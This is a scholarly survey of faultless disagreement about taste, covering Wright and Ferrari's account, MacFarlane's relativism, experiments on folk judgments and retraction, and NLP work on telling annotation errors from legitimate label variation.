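Wright's pâté example had already suggested that the two kinds of claim differ in what can defeat them. Ferrari and Wright give a provisional list of four kinds of defeater for the stronger claim, and Wright repeats the list in 2021.

- **Stability.** Someone's reactions may vary for no clear reason. A person who enjoys a casual game of bridge on some evenings and is quickly bored on others can say "I am enjoying the cards tonight" but shouldn't say "Bridge is fun."
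- **Community.** Other people may react very differently, as on the roller coaster. In another example, Ferrari calls the sushi delicious, finds that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and says that he is enjoying it at any rate.
- **Robustness.** More important values may override a reaction, even one that nearly everyone shares. The comic magician Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, and most of the audience laughed until they realized that he was ill. He was having a fatal heart attack. Conversely, someone who finds a birth disgusting to watch may withdraw the word on reflecting that births are normal and bring new people into the world.
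- **Typicality.** The speaker may be in a condition that distorts their reactions. Examples include alcohol, laughing gas, depression, bipolar illness, the aftertaste of strong toothpaste or blue cheese, and the effects of recent chemotherapy on the taste buds.

Some defeaters apply to some words but not others. In 2016 Wright counted the treatment of the geese among possible reasons to stop calling a pâté delicious. Ferrari and Wright think that learning how producers make foie gras may give someone good reason never to eat it, and even to campaign against it, but that it isn't clear this person should deny that it is delicious.

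To explain why toothpaste defeats a claim about food, Wright asks why people would want a way of talking with rules like this. Many things are more enjoyable in company. People already share many of their reactions and can acquire new ones, and cooks and comedians can study what causes them. It is therefore useful to be able to put a reaction forward as one that others might share, and for that purpose it helps if the reaction is dependable, comes from a healthy person and isn't cruel. Wright rejects the explanation that toothpaste makes the speaker worse at detecting whether the food is delicious, as fog makes people worse at spotting mountains, because it would bring back a fact for them to detect.

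This account is only an outline. MacFarlane had asked how rules for asserting and withdrawing "that's tasty" could explain the meaning of "if that's tasty, he'll eat it". Neither Ferrari and Wright nor Wright in 2021 gives an answer.

### Three conditions for a faultless disagreement

Wright can now say when two people disagree faultlessly. Ann and Ben do so if

- the rules for assertion support both Ben's claim that rhubarb is delicious and Ann's denial of it, because each has had the appropriate reaction;
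- no defeater applies, so there is no further information that would oblige either of them to take it back;
- assertions about taste don't have to meet any further standard of correctness, such as a more substantial kind of truth.

A dispute about a tip fails the last condition. If Ben has just brushed his teeth, his dispute with Ann fails the second condition. That condition concerns the information that exists, whether or not Ann and Ben have it, so they could think their disagreement was faultless and later learn that it wasn't.

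Suppose everyone Ann knows enjoys rhubarb. The community defeater may oblige her to stop calling it disgusting, but that doesn't mean she was wrong. On Wright's account she wasn't claiming that other people agree with her, so their enjoyment doesn't make her claim false. She didn't need to ask them before speaking. She may still say that she finds rhubarb disgusting, but she can no longer present her reaction as one for them to share.

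So a lone dissenter need not be mistaken, but she may have to give up the stronger claim. MacFarlane had doubted that people with unusual tastes have any such obligation. An evenly divided community is a more serious problem. If half the population loves rhubarb and half hates it, Ann and Ben both face widespread disagreement. If both must then report only their own reactions, they no longer disagree, and faultless disagreement would disappear just where opinions are most divided. Wright says only that a substantial lack of agreement "often" defeats a claim, not how much is too much or whose disagreement counts. He could reply that Ann and Ben may each keep their claim as long as enough people react as they do.

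### Why we argue about taste

Price objects that if nobody is at fault, there is nothing to argue about. This builds on the argument, which Kölbel had answered, that people have little motive to argue unless they treat disagreement as a sign of error. Price describes a community that doesn't treat disagreement that way, the Mo'ans, named after their "merely opinionated assertions". They are sincere and have grounds for what they say, but they let disagreements pass.

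Price thinks Wright turns speakers into Mo'ans when they talk about taste. If a waiter offers coffee and one diner says yes and another says no, it would be silly for them to keep contradicting each other. They may sometimes have a reason to coordinate, for example if the kitchen won't make a pot of tea for one. The benefits of shared enjoyment may also sometimes give people a reason to care about a disagreement over sushi. But in Price's view, people don't need such a reason to treat the other person as wrong.

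Price also points to disputes that "evaporate", using an example from the philosopher Lionel Shapiro. Dr. Adams says a patient may have Lyme disease, and Dr. Brown says this isn't possible. Each thinks the other has made a mistake. Then they discover that only Brown has seen the latest test results, which rule the disease out. Brown still thinks Lyme disease isn't possible, but no longer thinks Adams made a mistake. Price thinks disputes about taste can evaporate in the same way, and that this would be a mystery if there were no charge of fault to withdraw.

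Price holds that people begin by presuming that a disagreement on any subject involves fault. They can cancel the presumption with what he calls "escape hatches", such as "well, that's just my view", and are much readier to do so when they disagree about cheese than about the age of the Earth. Price compares arguing to a game of paintball in which players can call "time out", and says that Wright has taken away the players' weapons.

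Wright's community defeater gives a partial answer. If enough people side with Ann, Ben will have to stop calling rhubarb delicious, so he has a reason to win people over. The coffee drinkers have no such reason, because each will get their order whatever the others choose. But this doesn't explain why a single dissenter is enough to start an argument. Price explains that better, but his account somewhat weakens parity, because Ann can regard Ben's opinion as equally good only once she has stopped pressing her case.

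### Which areas lack the norm

Wright also has to explain how we know that calling an opinion false is a criticism when the topic is tips but not when it is food. Cognitive command can't settle this. Given the Simple Deduction, a dispute about rhubarb can be free of shortcomings only if a false opinion about rhubarb isn't a shortcoming, which is the question at issue.

Wright can appeal to the burden of proof. In a 1993 passage that Price quotes, he makes anti-realism the starting point in every debate and requires realists to show why we should abandon it. On this policy, truth about food is thin until someone identifies a property for "delicious" to stand for. The policy is more persuasive for food than for ethics, where many people already believe that there is something to be right about. In 2021 Wright doesn't try to say how far his account extends.

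Ferrari and Moruzzi, in *Ecumenical Alethic Pluralism*, also accept a kind of truth for taste that has no normative force. Their case depends on a relativist view of what taste judgments are about and how we know them. Eriksson looks instead at how people behave, and argues that moral judgments, unlike taste judgments, involve a disposition to challenge people who disagree. Eriksson says this disposition explains why moral disagreements seem to involve a mistake. Pietroiusti (2021) finds Eriksson's reasons for the contrast insufficient.

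Price doubts that there is a sharp line. Price once used the possibility of faultless disagreement to separate factual claims from others, but gave this up after reading Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein and rules. Any two people who have learned the same word may apply it differently to new cases, so faultless disagreement could arise on any subject. Subjects would then differ only in how often it arises and why.

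### Is parity part of the ordinary view?

Wright rejected both the intuitionist reply and MacFarlane's theory largely because of parity, the idea that opposing opinions about taste can be equally legitimate. In *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity* (2016), Ferrari accepts that relativists can block the Simple Deduction, but thinks that people call disputes about taste faultless because the disputants already regard each other's opinions as equally legitimate, and that relativists can't explain this.

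*Parity, Faultlessness, and Relativism*, a reply to both philosophers, denies that relativists ever promised to explain parity. Lasersohn, for example, thinks a disagreement seems faultless only from a neutral point of view. The reply adds that the explanation could run the other way, since people might learn to judge other people's disputes faultless and only later think the same about their own. Ferrari had asked relativists for an argument that parity isn't part of the ordinary view, but the reply puts the burden on those who say it is.

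The reply is right about the burden of proof, but Wright has some evidence on his side. People with an opinion say "Your opinion is as good as mine" to someone who disagrees with them. Experiments are needed to find out how many people would say it about food and what they would mean by it. The reply points out that the existing studies don't establish whether participants judged the disputes as onlookers or from the standpoint of their own opinions.

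## Experiments on whether speakers think both sides can be right, 2008 to 2022

Some studies ask people about disputes over their own opinions. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and taste. The taste statements concerned singers, writers and films rather than food, such as "Frank Sinatra was a better singer than is Michael Bolton." Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement and classed it as true, false or an opinion.

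The experimenters then picked statements on which a participant had a strong view and told them that someone else disagreed. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that they might be mistaken themselves, or something else. Participants who called a statement true or false and thought one person was mistaken scored 3. Those who called it an opinion and thought neither need be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. A second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five students from Princeton's seminary, replaced the choice between "true", "false" and "opinion" with a question about whether there can be a correct answer.

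| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morals | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

An average of 1.34 is possible only if at least about two thirds of the answers scored 1. So most participants had a firm opinion about, say, two singers, and still allowed that someone who disagreed might not be mistaken. This is evidence for the attitude Wright calls parity, and against realists who say ordinary people think one side of a disagreement about taste must be wrong. It doesn't favour contextualists, relativists or Wright over one another, because they all expect it.

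The results depended on the wording. Participants agreed strongly that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, but only 16 percent called the statement true. In the second experiment, 25 percent said that there could be a correct answer. The option "possible that neither you nor the other person is mistaken" is also weak evidence that people think both sides can be right, since they might choose it out of uncertainty.

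### Beauty

Many philosophers since Kant have thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful, unlike someone who calls a food tasty, expects everyone to agree. Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), tested this on 30 people in Paris with an average age of 22. In one story, Agathe and Ulrich hear a nightingale. Agathe calls the song beautiful and Ulrich says that it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that only one of them is right, that both are right, that both are wrong, or that "it makes no sense to speak in terms of correctness" because everyone is entitled to an opinion.

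Nine stories were about beauty, three each for works of art, natural objects and people's looks. Three were about plain facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three about things like Brussels sprouts and the feel of silk. Participants scored a point each time they said that only one person was right, for a score of 0 to 3 on each kind of story. The averages for beauty were below the midpoint and did not differ significantly from those for sprouts and silk. The averages for facts were much higher. Another 30 people gave the same pattern of answers about ugliness. Cova and Pain then asked 20 people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two said that one person would be right and the other wrong.

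The last answer option says both that correctness doesn't apply and that everyone is entitled to an opinion. The first claim is roughly Ayer's view of value judgments, but people also make the second when they think an opinion is false. Someone who thought Ulrich was wrong about the nightingale could therefore have chosen that option out of politeness. The experiment shows that few people insist on a single right answer about beauty, but it doesn't show why.

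The main result held up in a much larger study of more than 2,000 people in 19 countries, reported by Cova and colleagues in 2019. Answers varied considerably from place to place, but most people did not treat their own judgments of beauty as valid for everyone. The ages of the earlier participants may also have affected the results. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger people treat moral statements as less objective than older people do. If the same is true of taste, studies of students will exaggerate how tolerant people are.

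### Children and adults on "pretty" and "tall"

In *Could both be right?*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2017) compared different kinds of words using an invented object called a pimwit, a thin purple cylinder with spots. Two puppets each looked at a set of pimwits, then met and disagreed about whether a new one of middling height was spotted, tall or pretty. Participants, who could see all the pimwits, said whether each puppet was wrong or "could be right".

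When the puppets had seen different sets, all 25 adults said that both could be right about "tall" and "pretty", but only 24 percent said so about "spotted". Contextualists can easily explain the result for "tall", because each puppet may mean tall compared with the pimwits it has seen. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore showed both puppets the same set and tested 33 more adults. Only 56 percent said that both could be right about "tall", while almost everyone still said so about "pretty". Adults also attributed disputes over "pretty" to the puppets' opinions, not to the objects the puppets had seen.

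So "pretty" seems to depend on a person even when the comparison is shared. Glanzberg's hidden experiencer and Lasersohn's judge would each account for this. As in Goodwin and Darley's study, the adults usually had a view of their own. When asked afterwards, 91 percent of the first group called the pimwit pretty, so they were willing to say that a puppet who disagreed with them could be right. A weakness of the question was that it concerned one puppet at a time, so a participant could think that either puppet might be right without thinking that both were.

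A later study by the same researchers, *Faultless disagreement judgments track adults' estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs*, suggests that adults' judgments that both sides can be right vary with how many people they expect to agree that a word fits an object. This is consistent with Ferrari and Wright's idea that widespread disagreement affects what a person may claim. It also means that people may be reporting how common they think an opinion is.

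Children were much less tolerant. Of 71 children aged four to nine, most sided with the puppet that shared their own view, though older children did so less often. In a final experiment, 24 eight- and nine-year-olds judged puppets that had seen identical sets. They said that both could be right 67 percent of the time for "pretty", 38 percent for "tall" and 1 percent for "spotted". They gave this answer on 98 percent of the practice disputes designed to be faultless, so they had understood the task. In a study of 108 participants, *Understanding the Truth about Subjectivity*, Rowley and Robinson had similarly found that six- and eight-year-olds were more likely than adults to say that people could find a single truth about a matter of taste.

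Kölbel thinks we learn which subjects allow faultless disagreement as we learn to talk. These children had presumably been using words like "pretty" for years, so either they hadn't fully mastered the words or tolerance isn't part of what the words mean. Foushee and Srinivasan also suggest that adults may say "both could be right" partly because of social pressure, while privately treating their own view as the correct one.

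### Disagreement when nobody has to be incorrect

None of these studies tested whether the two people really disagreed. That matters because critics of contextualism argue that if two people disagree, their claims must contradict each other. Khoo and Knobe's *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018) tested this inference for moral claims. In their story, Dylan tries out a new knife by stabbing a passerby. Jim says that Dylan did something morally wrong, and another speaker says that he did not. Depending on the version, the other speaker comes from Jim's own culture, a tribe in the Amazon or another planet.

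In the second of their three experiments, 521 people rated one of two statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Jim's opponent | "At least one of their judgments must be incorrect" | "Jim and Sam disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| From the same culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| From an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 |

An earlier experiment with 248 people had asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other speaker's claim by saying "No", with similar results. In a third experiment, with 299 people, an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. Participants gave high ratings both to saying "No" (5.6) and to the statement that someone must be incorrect (5.2).

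The results help contextualists, who can say that Ann and Ben disagree even if their sentences have compatible contents. Khoo and Knobe, like Stephenson, explain such disagreements as incompatible proposals to the other people in the conversation. The results also count against Iacona's suggestion that no single dispute strikes people as both faultless and a disagreement. But the evidence is limited. Each participant rated only one of the statements, so the averages don't show how many people would accept that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagree and also deny that either must be incorrect. An average of 4.2 is close to the midpoint, and nobody in these experiments judged a dispute about taste.

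People might also have taken "incorrect" to mean "unjustified". Khoo and Knobe reply that in an earlier study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, participants called a false claim incorrect even when they thought the speaker had good reason to make it. The use of extraterrestrials as disputants is a more serious problem. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) varied, among other things, whether the alien could understand the harmful act. With these design changes, many more people said there was a single right answer. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo likewise found that answers depend heavily on the moral claim and on whether the disputants are alike. The gap between judgments of disagreement and judgments of incorrectness may therefore result partly from the choice of strange opponents.

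### Taking back praise for fish sticks

Experimenters can use changes of taste to test relativism against contextualism, because the two theories make different predictions about them. MacFarlane's rule requires people to retract earlier claims that are untrue by their present taste. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, turned MacFarlane's example into a story. John is five, loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them. Sally says either "So what you said back when you were five was false" or "So you are required to take back what you said". Participants rated their agreement with her from 1 to 7.

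In the first experiment, with 164 people, the average was 2.24 for "false" and 2.77 for "required". A story about sandcastles and the word "fun" gave 2.21 and 2.34. A reader might think that a remark lapses after twenty years, so Kneer had 87 people judge a story in which a man praises salmon in a restaurant and goes off it within weeks. The averages were 2.41 and 2.51. Finally, 297 people judged versions in which the speaker's taste did or did not change:

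| The speaker's taste | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, not now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Liked it then and now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Disliked it then and now | 5.96 | 4.25 |

Participants treated the person whose taste had changed almost the same as the person whose taste had not, as simple contextualism predicts. The answers about falsity are a problem for MacFarlane, non-indexical contextualism and Wright's later account, which imply that the man should be willing to call his childhood remark false.

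However, people may take "false" to imply more than Wright does. Sally's remark sounds like an accusation, and participants who rejected it may only have meant that her brother had made no mistake. The word "was" may also have led them to judge from the boy's point of view.

The word "required" causes a different difficulty. Even when the speaker had never liked the food, so that the remark was false from the start, average agreement that the speaker was required to take it back was only 4.25, about the midpoint. Kneer concludes that no rule of retraction governs assertion, but participants may have thought that nobody owes anyone a retraction of a remark about fish sticks. In 2014, Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin had found that people thought it "appropriate" for a speaker to take back a claim about what might be the case, although they didn't think the claim had been false. Kneer found that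 people disagreed that taking it back was "required". Kneer's explanation, that something can be appropriate without being required, is plausible, but it leaves open whether either word expresses MacFarlane's rule.

### The direction of the change

Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, avoided words like "required" because people may take them to refer to moral or social rules instead of rules of language. They asked 289 people what they would say themselves. Participants imagined trying Yumble, a new bubblegum, and telling a friend either that it was tasty or that it wasn't. They then imagined that a few weeks later their taste had changed but the gum had not, and that the friend reminded them of the remark. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two replies. One began "What I said was true" and the other "What I said was false",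 and both then stated the participant's new opinion.

| Change of taste | "What I said was true" | "What I said was false" |
|---|---|---|
| From disliking to liking | 38 | 54 |
| From liking to disliking | 47 | 43 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The averages are near the middle, but most individuals were not undecided, since the typical gap between a person's two ratings was more than 50 points. Some people answered as relativists predict and others as contextualists predict. MacFarlane and the philosopher Diana Raffman are divided in the same way, since Raffman would have no inclination to retract in such cases.

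The same pattern appeared when 251 people judged the same stories with "tastes good" and "tastes bad", so the word "not" does not explain it. Another 252 people read stories in which they had said "I find Yumble tasty" or "I don't find Yumble tasty". They clearly preferred "What I said was true", whichever way their taste had changed. This shows that people understood the task, and it is evidence against the simplest contextualism, on which "Yumble is tasty" and "I find Yumble tasty" mean the same thing.

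Dinges and Zakkou propose that "tasty" has both a relativist and a contextualist reading, and that different people choose different ones. They attribute the effect of direction to a separate preference for interpreting speakers negatively. Another explanation is that people who come to like a gum think their first impression was hasty, while people who tire of it have no reason to doubt that they enjoyed it at first. Some "false" answers would then correct a mistake, like the climber's retraction after looking at the map, and would not support relative truth. Kneer worries that relativism, if made flexible enough, would fit almost any result.

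It isn't clear why Kneer's participants were so much more united. The delay is not the reason, since the salmon story also took only weeks. Kneer's participants judged someone else's accusation, while Dinges and Zakkou's compared two replies of their own. One of these, "What I said was true. Still, Yumble isn't tasty", is awkward if the speaker means "tasty to me now". Dinges and Zakkou answer that contextualists should still expect people to prefer an awkward truth to a falsehood.

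### What surveys can show about meaning

Kneer argues that surveys can refute a proposed rule of language because such rules depend on what speakers do. Unlike a law, a linguistic rule does not exist if nobody follows it. This seems right, but people can follow a rule without being able to recognize a statement of it, as they do with most of grammar. MacFarlane's rule concerns what the grown man does when someone reminds him of his remark, but Kneer's participants judged only whether Sally was right to demand a retraction. Dinges and Zakkou come closer to testing the rule, though their participants only imagined the conversation.

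Answers depend on beliefs about the world as well as on meaning. Khoo and Knobe give the example of two people in different places, one of whom says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" while the other says that it is not. People who know some physics will say that one of them must be wrong, although "here" refers to a different place each time. Similarly, someone who believes that all healthy people enjoy the same foods will say that Ann or Ben is wrong about rhubarb, even if "tasty" means "tasty to me". Goodwin and Darley's participants classed 61 percent of their answers about the wrongness of robbing a bank as true, but only 2 percent of those about the permissibility of abortion, and moral words seem unlikely to change their meaning between the two topics.

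A better test of MacFarlane's rule would be to remind people that they once praised a food they now dislike and record what they say.

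## Telling annotation errors from legitimate differences, 2015 to 2026

Researchers who prepare data for language technology face a practical version of the question about sushi when raters give the same sentence conflicting labels. For a long time they usually treated every such conflict as a mistake. Over the past decade or so, a growing number have argued that some conflicts carry information, and have tried to separate these from mistakes.

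Much of this work concerns natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. A 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, which Plank cites, found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data, although taste plays no obvious part in the task.

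### Agreement as a test of quality

The traditional test of a set of labels is how often raters agree. Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers correct for chance. The best-known correction is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters sort 100 comments into toxic and harmless. Each calls 10 of them toxic, and they agree on 90. Because both raters call most comments harmless, chance alone would give agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

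Once raters have agreed well enough on a shared batch, a project may give each of them a separate portion of the remaining data to save time and money, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes. Each of these remaining items then has only one label, so nobody can see whether another rater would have disagreed.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that each item has one correct label. They had asked online workers which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence concerned patients with kidney failure who develop a disease after receiving gadolinium. Some workers labeled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and Aroyo and Welty thought both answers reasonable. Workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one in which people short of antibiotics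 used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The amount of disagreement therefore indicated how clearly a sentence expressed a relation.

Aroyo and Welty scored each sentence by how much workers agreed on the relation it expressed. They counted the votes for each relation and divided the largest count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If eight workers chose "treats" and six chose "prevents", the score would be 8/√(64 + 36) = 0.8, while a unanimous vote gives 1. They gave sentences with low scores less weight when training a program on the data.

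They also doubted that longer instructions improve labels. The instructions for one 2002 project told raters to treat geographic relations as static, so raters had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from it. Such a rule produces agreement by making people choose labels they may not believe.

Aroyo and Welty still treated some unusual labels as signs of poor work. They set aside the least clear sentences, then classed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90 percent effective at finding these workers. The workers gave no reasons for their labels, so in effect the crowd decided who was low quality. A worker who noticed something that everyone else had missed would look the same as a careless one.

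Aroyo and Welty's examples don't support their conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. If one worker looks for what the sentence about DDT states and another for what it implies, they are answering different questions, like William James's campers arguing about the squirrel. Similarly, the medical experts in the study labeled a sentence as stating that hemophilia causes a joint disease because they knew that it does, although the sentence mentioned only that a physician had identified a relationship. To show that truth is relative, one would need raters who understand the sentence and the question in the same way and still contradict each other without either being mistaken.

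### Perspectivism and human label variation

If raters' differences carry information, developers have to decide what to do with it. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two policies. Under weak perspectivism, a project collects many opinions about each item and reduces them to one label, for example by a weighted vote or a meeting of experts. Under strong perspectivism, it keeps all the labels when it trains and tests a model. The simplest way is to repeat each training item once for each rater's label.

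To choose between the policies, they suggest placing each task on a spectrum by how much people's judgments agree. But low agreement doesn't show that a subject is a matter of opinion, so the spectrum puts hard questions and matters of taste in the same place. They themselves cite kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting restricted blood flow from recordings of brain activity. Two pathologists who grade a slide differently may both be careful, but patients would not accept that each grade is right for the pathologist who gave it.

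Plank's term "human label variation" covers plausible differences between labels. She chose "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. The causes she mentions include ambiguous items, uncertain raters, questions with several correct answers, and genuine disagreement. Only the last could be a faultless disagreement in Kölbel's sense, since the others need not involve one person believing what another denies. Errors, by contrast, come from things like lapses of attention. Plank called for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case.

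*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; *Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself") adds misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces to the list of errors. It reports that error alone explains fewer than a quarter of the conflicts in two sets of comparisons used to train chat models. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers still treat human disagreement as technical noise.

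### Rewriting ambiguous sentences

Removing an ambiguity and asking again can show whether it caused a conflict. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, 2023) did this with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 premise–hypothesis pairs, of which 35.2 percent are ambiguous. They wrote or selected some of the pairs, and a language model generated the rest by imitating pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Linguistics students then chose every label that fit some reading of a pair and rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each reading. Members of the research team checked and merged the students' work.

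Nine online workers reviewed each ambiguous pair in three steps:

1. They chose a single label for the original pair, as in ordinary labeling.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three candidate readings, and said which were possible. Usually one of the three was a distractor, which the researchers made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back.
3. They labeled the pair again with each candidate reading in place of the ambiguous sentence.

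For the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis that they are not a couple, five workers chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". When the premise said that they are married to each other, all nine chose "contradiction". When it said that they are both married, seven chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment", perhaps because they took it to mean that each had a different spouse.

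Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. Across all the ambiguous pairs, kappa was 0.12 in the first step and 0.67 for the rewritten pairs. If workers had used the three labels equally often, these values would mean that two workers agreed about 41 and 78 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 33 percent by guessing. Workers also accepted 96.7 percent of the true readings as possible, so most of them could see both meanings, although they had to pick one label at first.

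This is strong evidence that many apparent disagreements about these sentences were merely verbal. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because Liu and colleagues deliberately collected ambiguous pairs. Workers were also lenient in the second step, accepting 46.7 percent of the distractors, though a distractor made by translating a sentence into Yoruba and back may still be a fair paraphrase. The linguists and the research team decided which readings each sentence has, and the workers could only accept or reject those readings.

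Some researchers still count ambiguity as a source of error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) divides errors into systematic ones, which come from ambiguity in the task and are largely unavoidable, and random ones, which come from causes such as fatigue and lapses of attention. The two kinds of cause are much the same as Plank's, but under this scheme a worker who takes "married" to mean "both married" may be in error even though the sentence allows that reading.

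### Asking raters whether they stand by their reasons

When a sentence has no obvious second meaning, a researcher can ask raters why they chose their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected explanations from ordinary raters as they worked, and found that many of their differences arose because they were answering different implicit questions about the same text. In about 13 percent of the data, raters gave the same label for different reasons, so comparing labels alone can miss differences in reasoning, and perhaps also labels given for bad reasons.

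*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to look for errors. Four raters, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, labeled 500 premise–hypothesis pairs that earlier raters had disagreed about. They could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each rater judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The procedure resembles a test of MacFarlane's idea of retraction, except that the raters might not recognize their own explanations.

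VariErr counts a label as an error if, in a second round, none of the people who gave it still accepts the explanation they wrote for it. In one example, the premise said that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people, and the hypothesis said that their presence helped to convert people. One rater labeled this "entailment" and explained that the speaker does not understand, which has nothing to do with either sentence. In the second round all four raters rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it.

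The raters failed to endorse 221 of their own explanations, and as a result 129 of the 878 labels in the data counted as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that raters found errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6 percent. Since 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs, that figure must include pairs where a rater rejected one explanation but another rater's explanation still supported the label. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several labels per item. An average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so much of the variation persisted after the raters reconsidered their explanations.

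The number of errors depends heavily on whose judgment counts. In one item, the premise was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "contradiction" because the premise mentions cents and not $5, but later rejected this reason, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted the explanation, so the label is an error by the first rater's own judgment but legitimate by the majority of the others. Across the whole collection, using the majority of the other raters would have removed 236 labels, compared with 129 using the raters' judgments of their own labels.

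Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the rater who gave a label judge whether it was an error, which protects unusual opinions from the majority. This also protects lasting misunderstandings, because a rater who misread the instructions will probably endorse the same label a month later. A rater may also withdraw a label that was not a mistake. MacFarlane stressed that retraction need not admit fault, and these raters had since read other people's reasons, which may have persuaded them to prefer another reasonable reading. Some second judgments are probably careless as well. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that raters contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

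### Letting models look for errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether programs could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table gives the percentage of real errors among the top 100 and the average precision, which is higher when errors are nearer the top of the whole ranking.

| How the labels were ranked | Errors in the top 100 (%) | Average precision (%) |
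|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Datamaps, which flags labels that a small model finds hard to learn | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46.0 | 31.3 |
| How few raters chose the label | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| How few approvals the explanations got from other raters | 47.0 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 almost matched the human raters at the top of the list but did worse further down. It was also given the explanations, which Datamaps was not. The best result, an average precision of 50.4 percent, came from ranking labels by how few raters chose them and using Datamaps to break ties. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to current models. The task would still be difficult for a stronger model, because it would have to predict which of their own explanations four particular people would reject.

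*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng 2025) replaced the human raters with language models in both rounds. A model wrote as many reasons as it could for each label, then scored how well each reason supported the label. A label counted as an error if all its scores fell below a threshold. Before the scoring, most models gave reasons for all three labels for every pair, while the human raters had given reasons for 1.76 labels per pair on average. The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects which reasons count as invalid.

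Zuo and colleagues also checked whether removing errors makes the data more useful. They trained small models on the VariErr labels and tested how well the models predicted 100 online raters' answers to other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that the VariErr raters themselves had rejected made the predictions worse. For one model, the distance between the predicted and actual spread of answers rose from 0.17 to 0.25. Removing the labels that language models had flagged helped the models predict which labels people chose, but generally did not bring the predicted spread of answers closer to the actual one.

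The VariErr raters may have rejected some labels that many people find reasonable. Alternatively, the 100 raters may have made careless choices, which a model that learns only from valid labels would predict less well. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it treats the 100 raters' answers as the standard.

### One true label, one per group or one per rater

Collecting explanations is expensive, and most existing data has none. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate mistakes from differences using only the labels and some information about the raters' backgrounds. Their statistical model assumes that every item has one true label for each group of raters, and that a rater either gives their group's true label or "spams", choosing a label without regard to the item. The model estimates each group's labels and each rater's reliability together.

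A test of the program NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Older methods, which look for a single true label, recovered the majority's opinions but missed more and more of the minority's as the two groups' opinions diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of the raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their real reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method.

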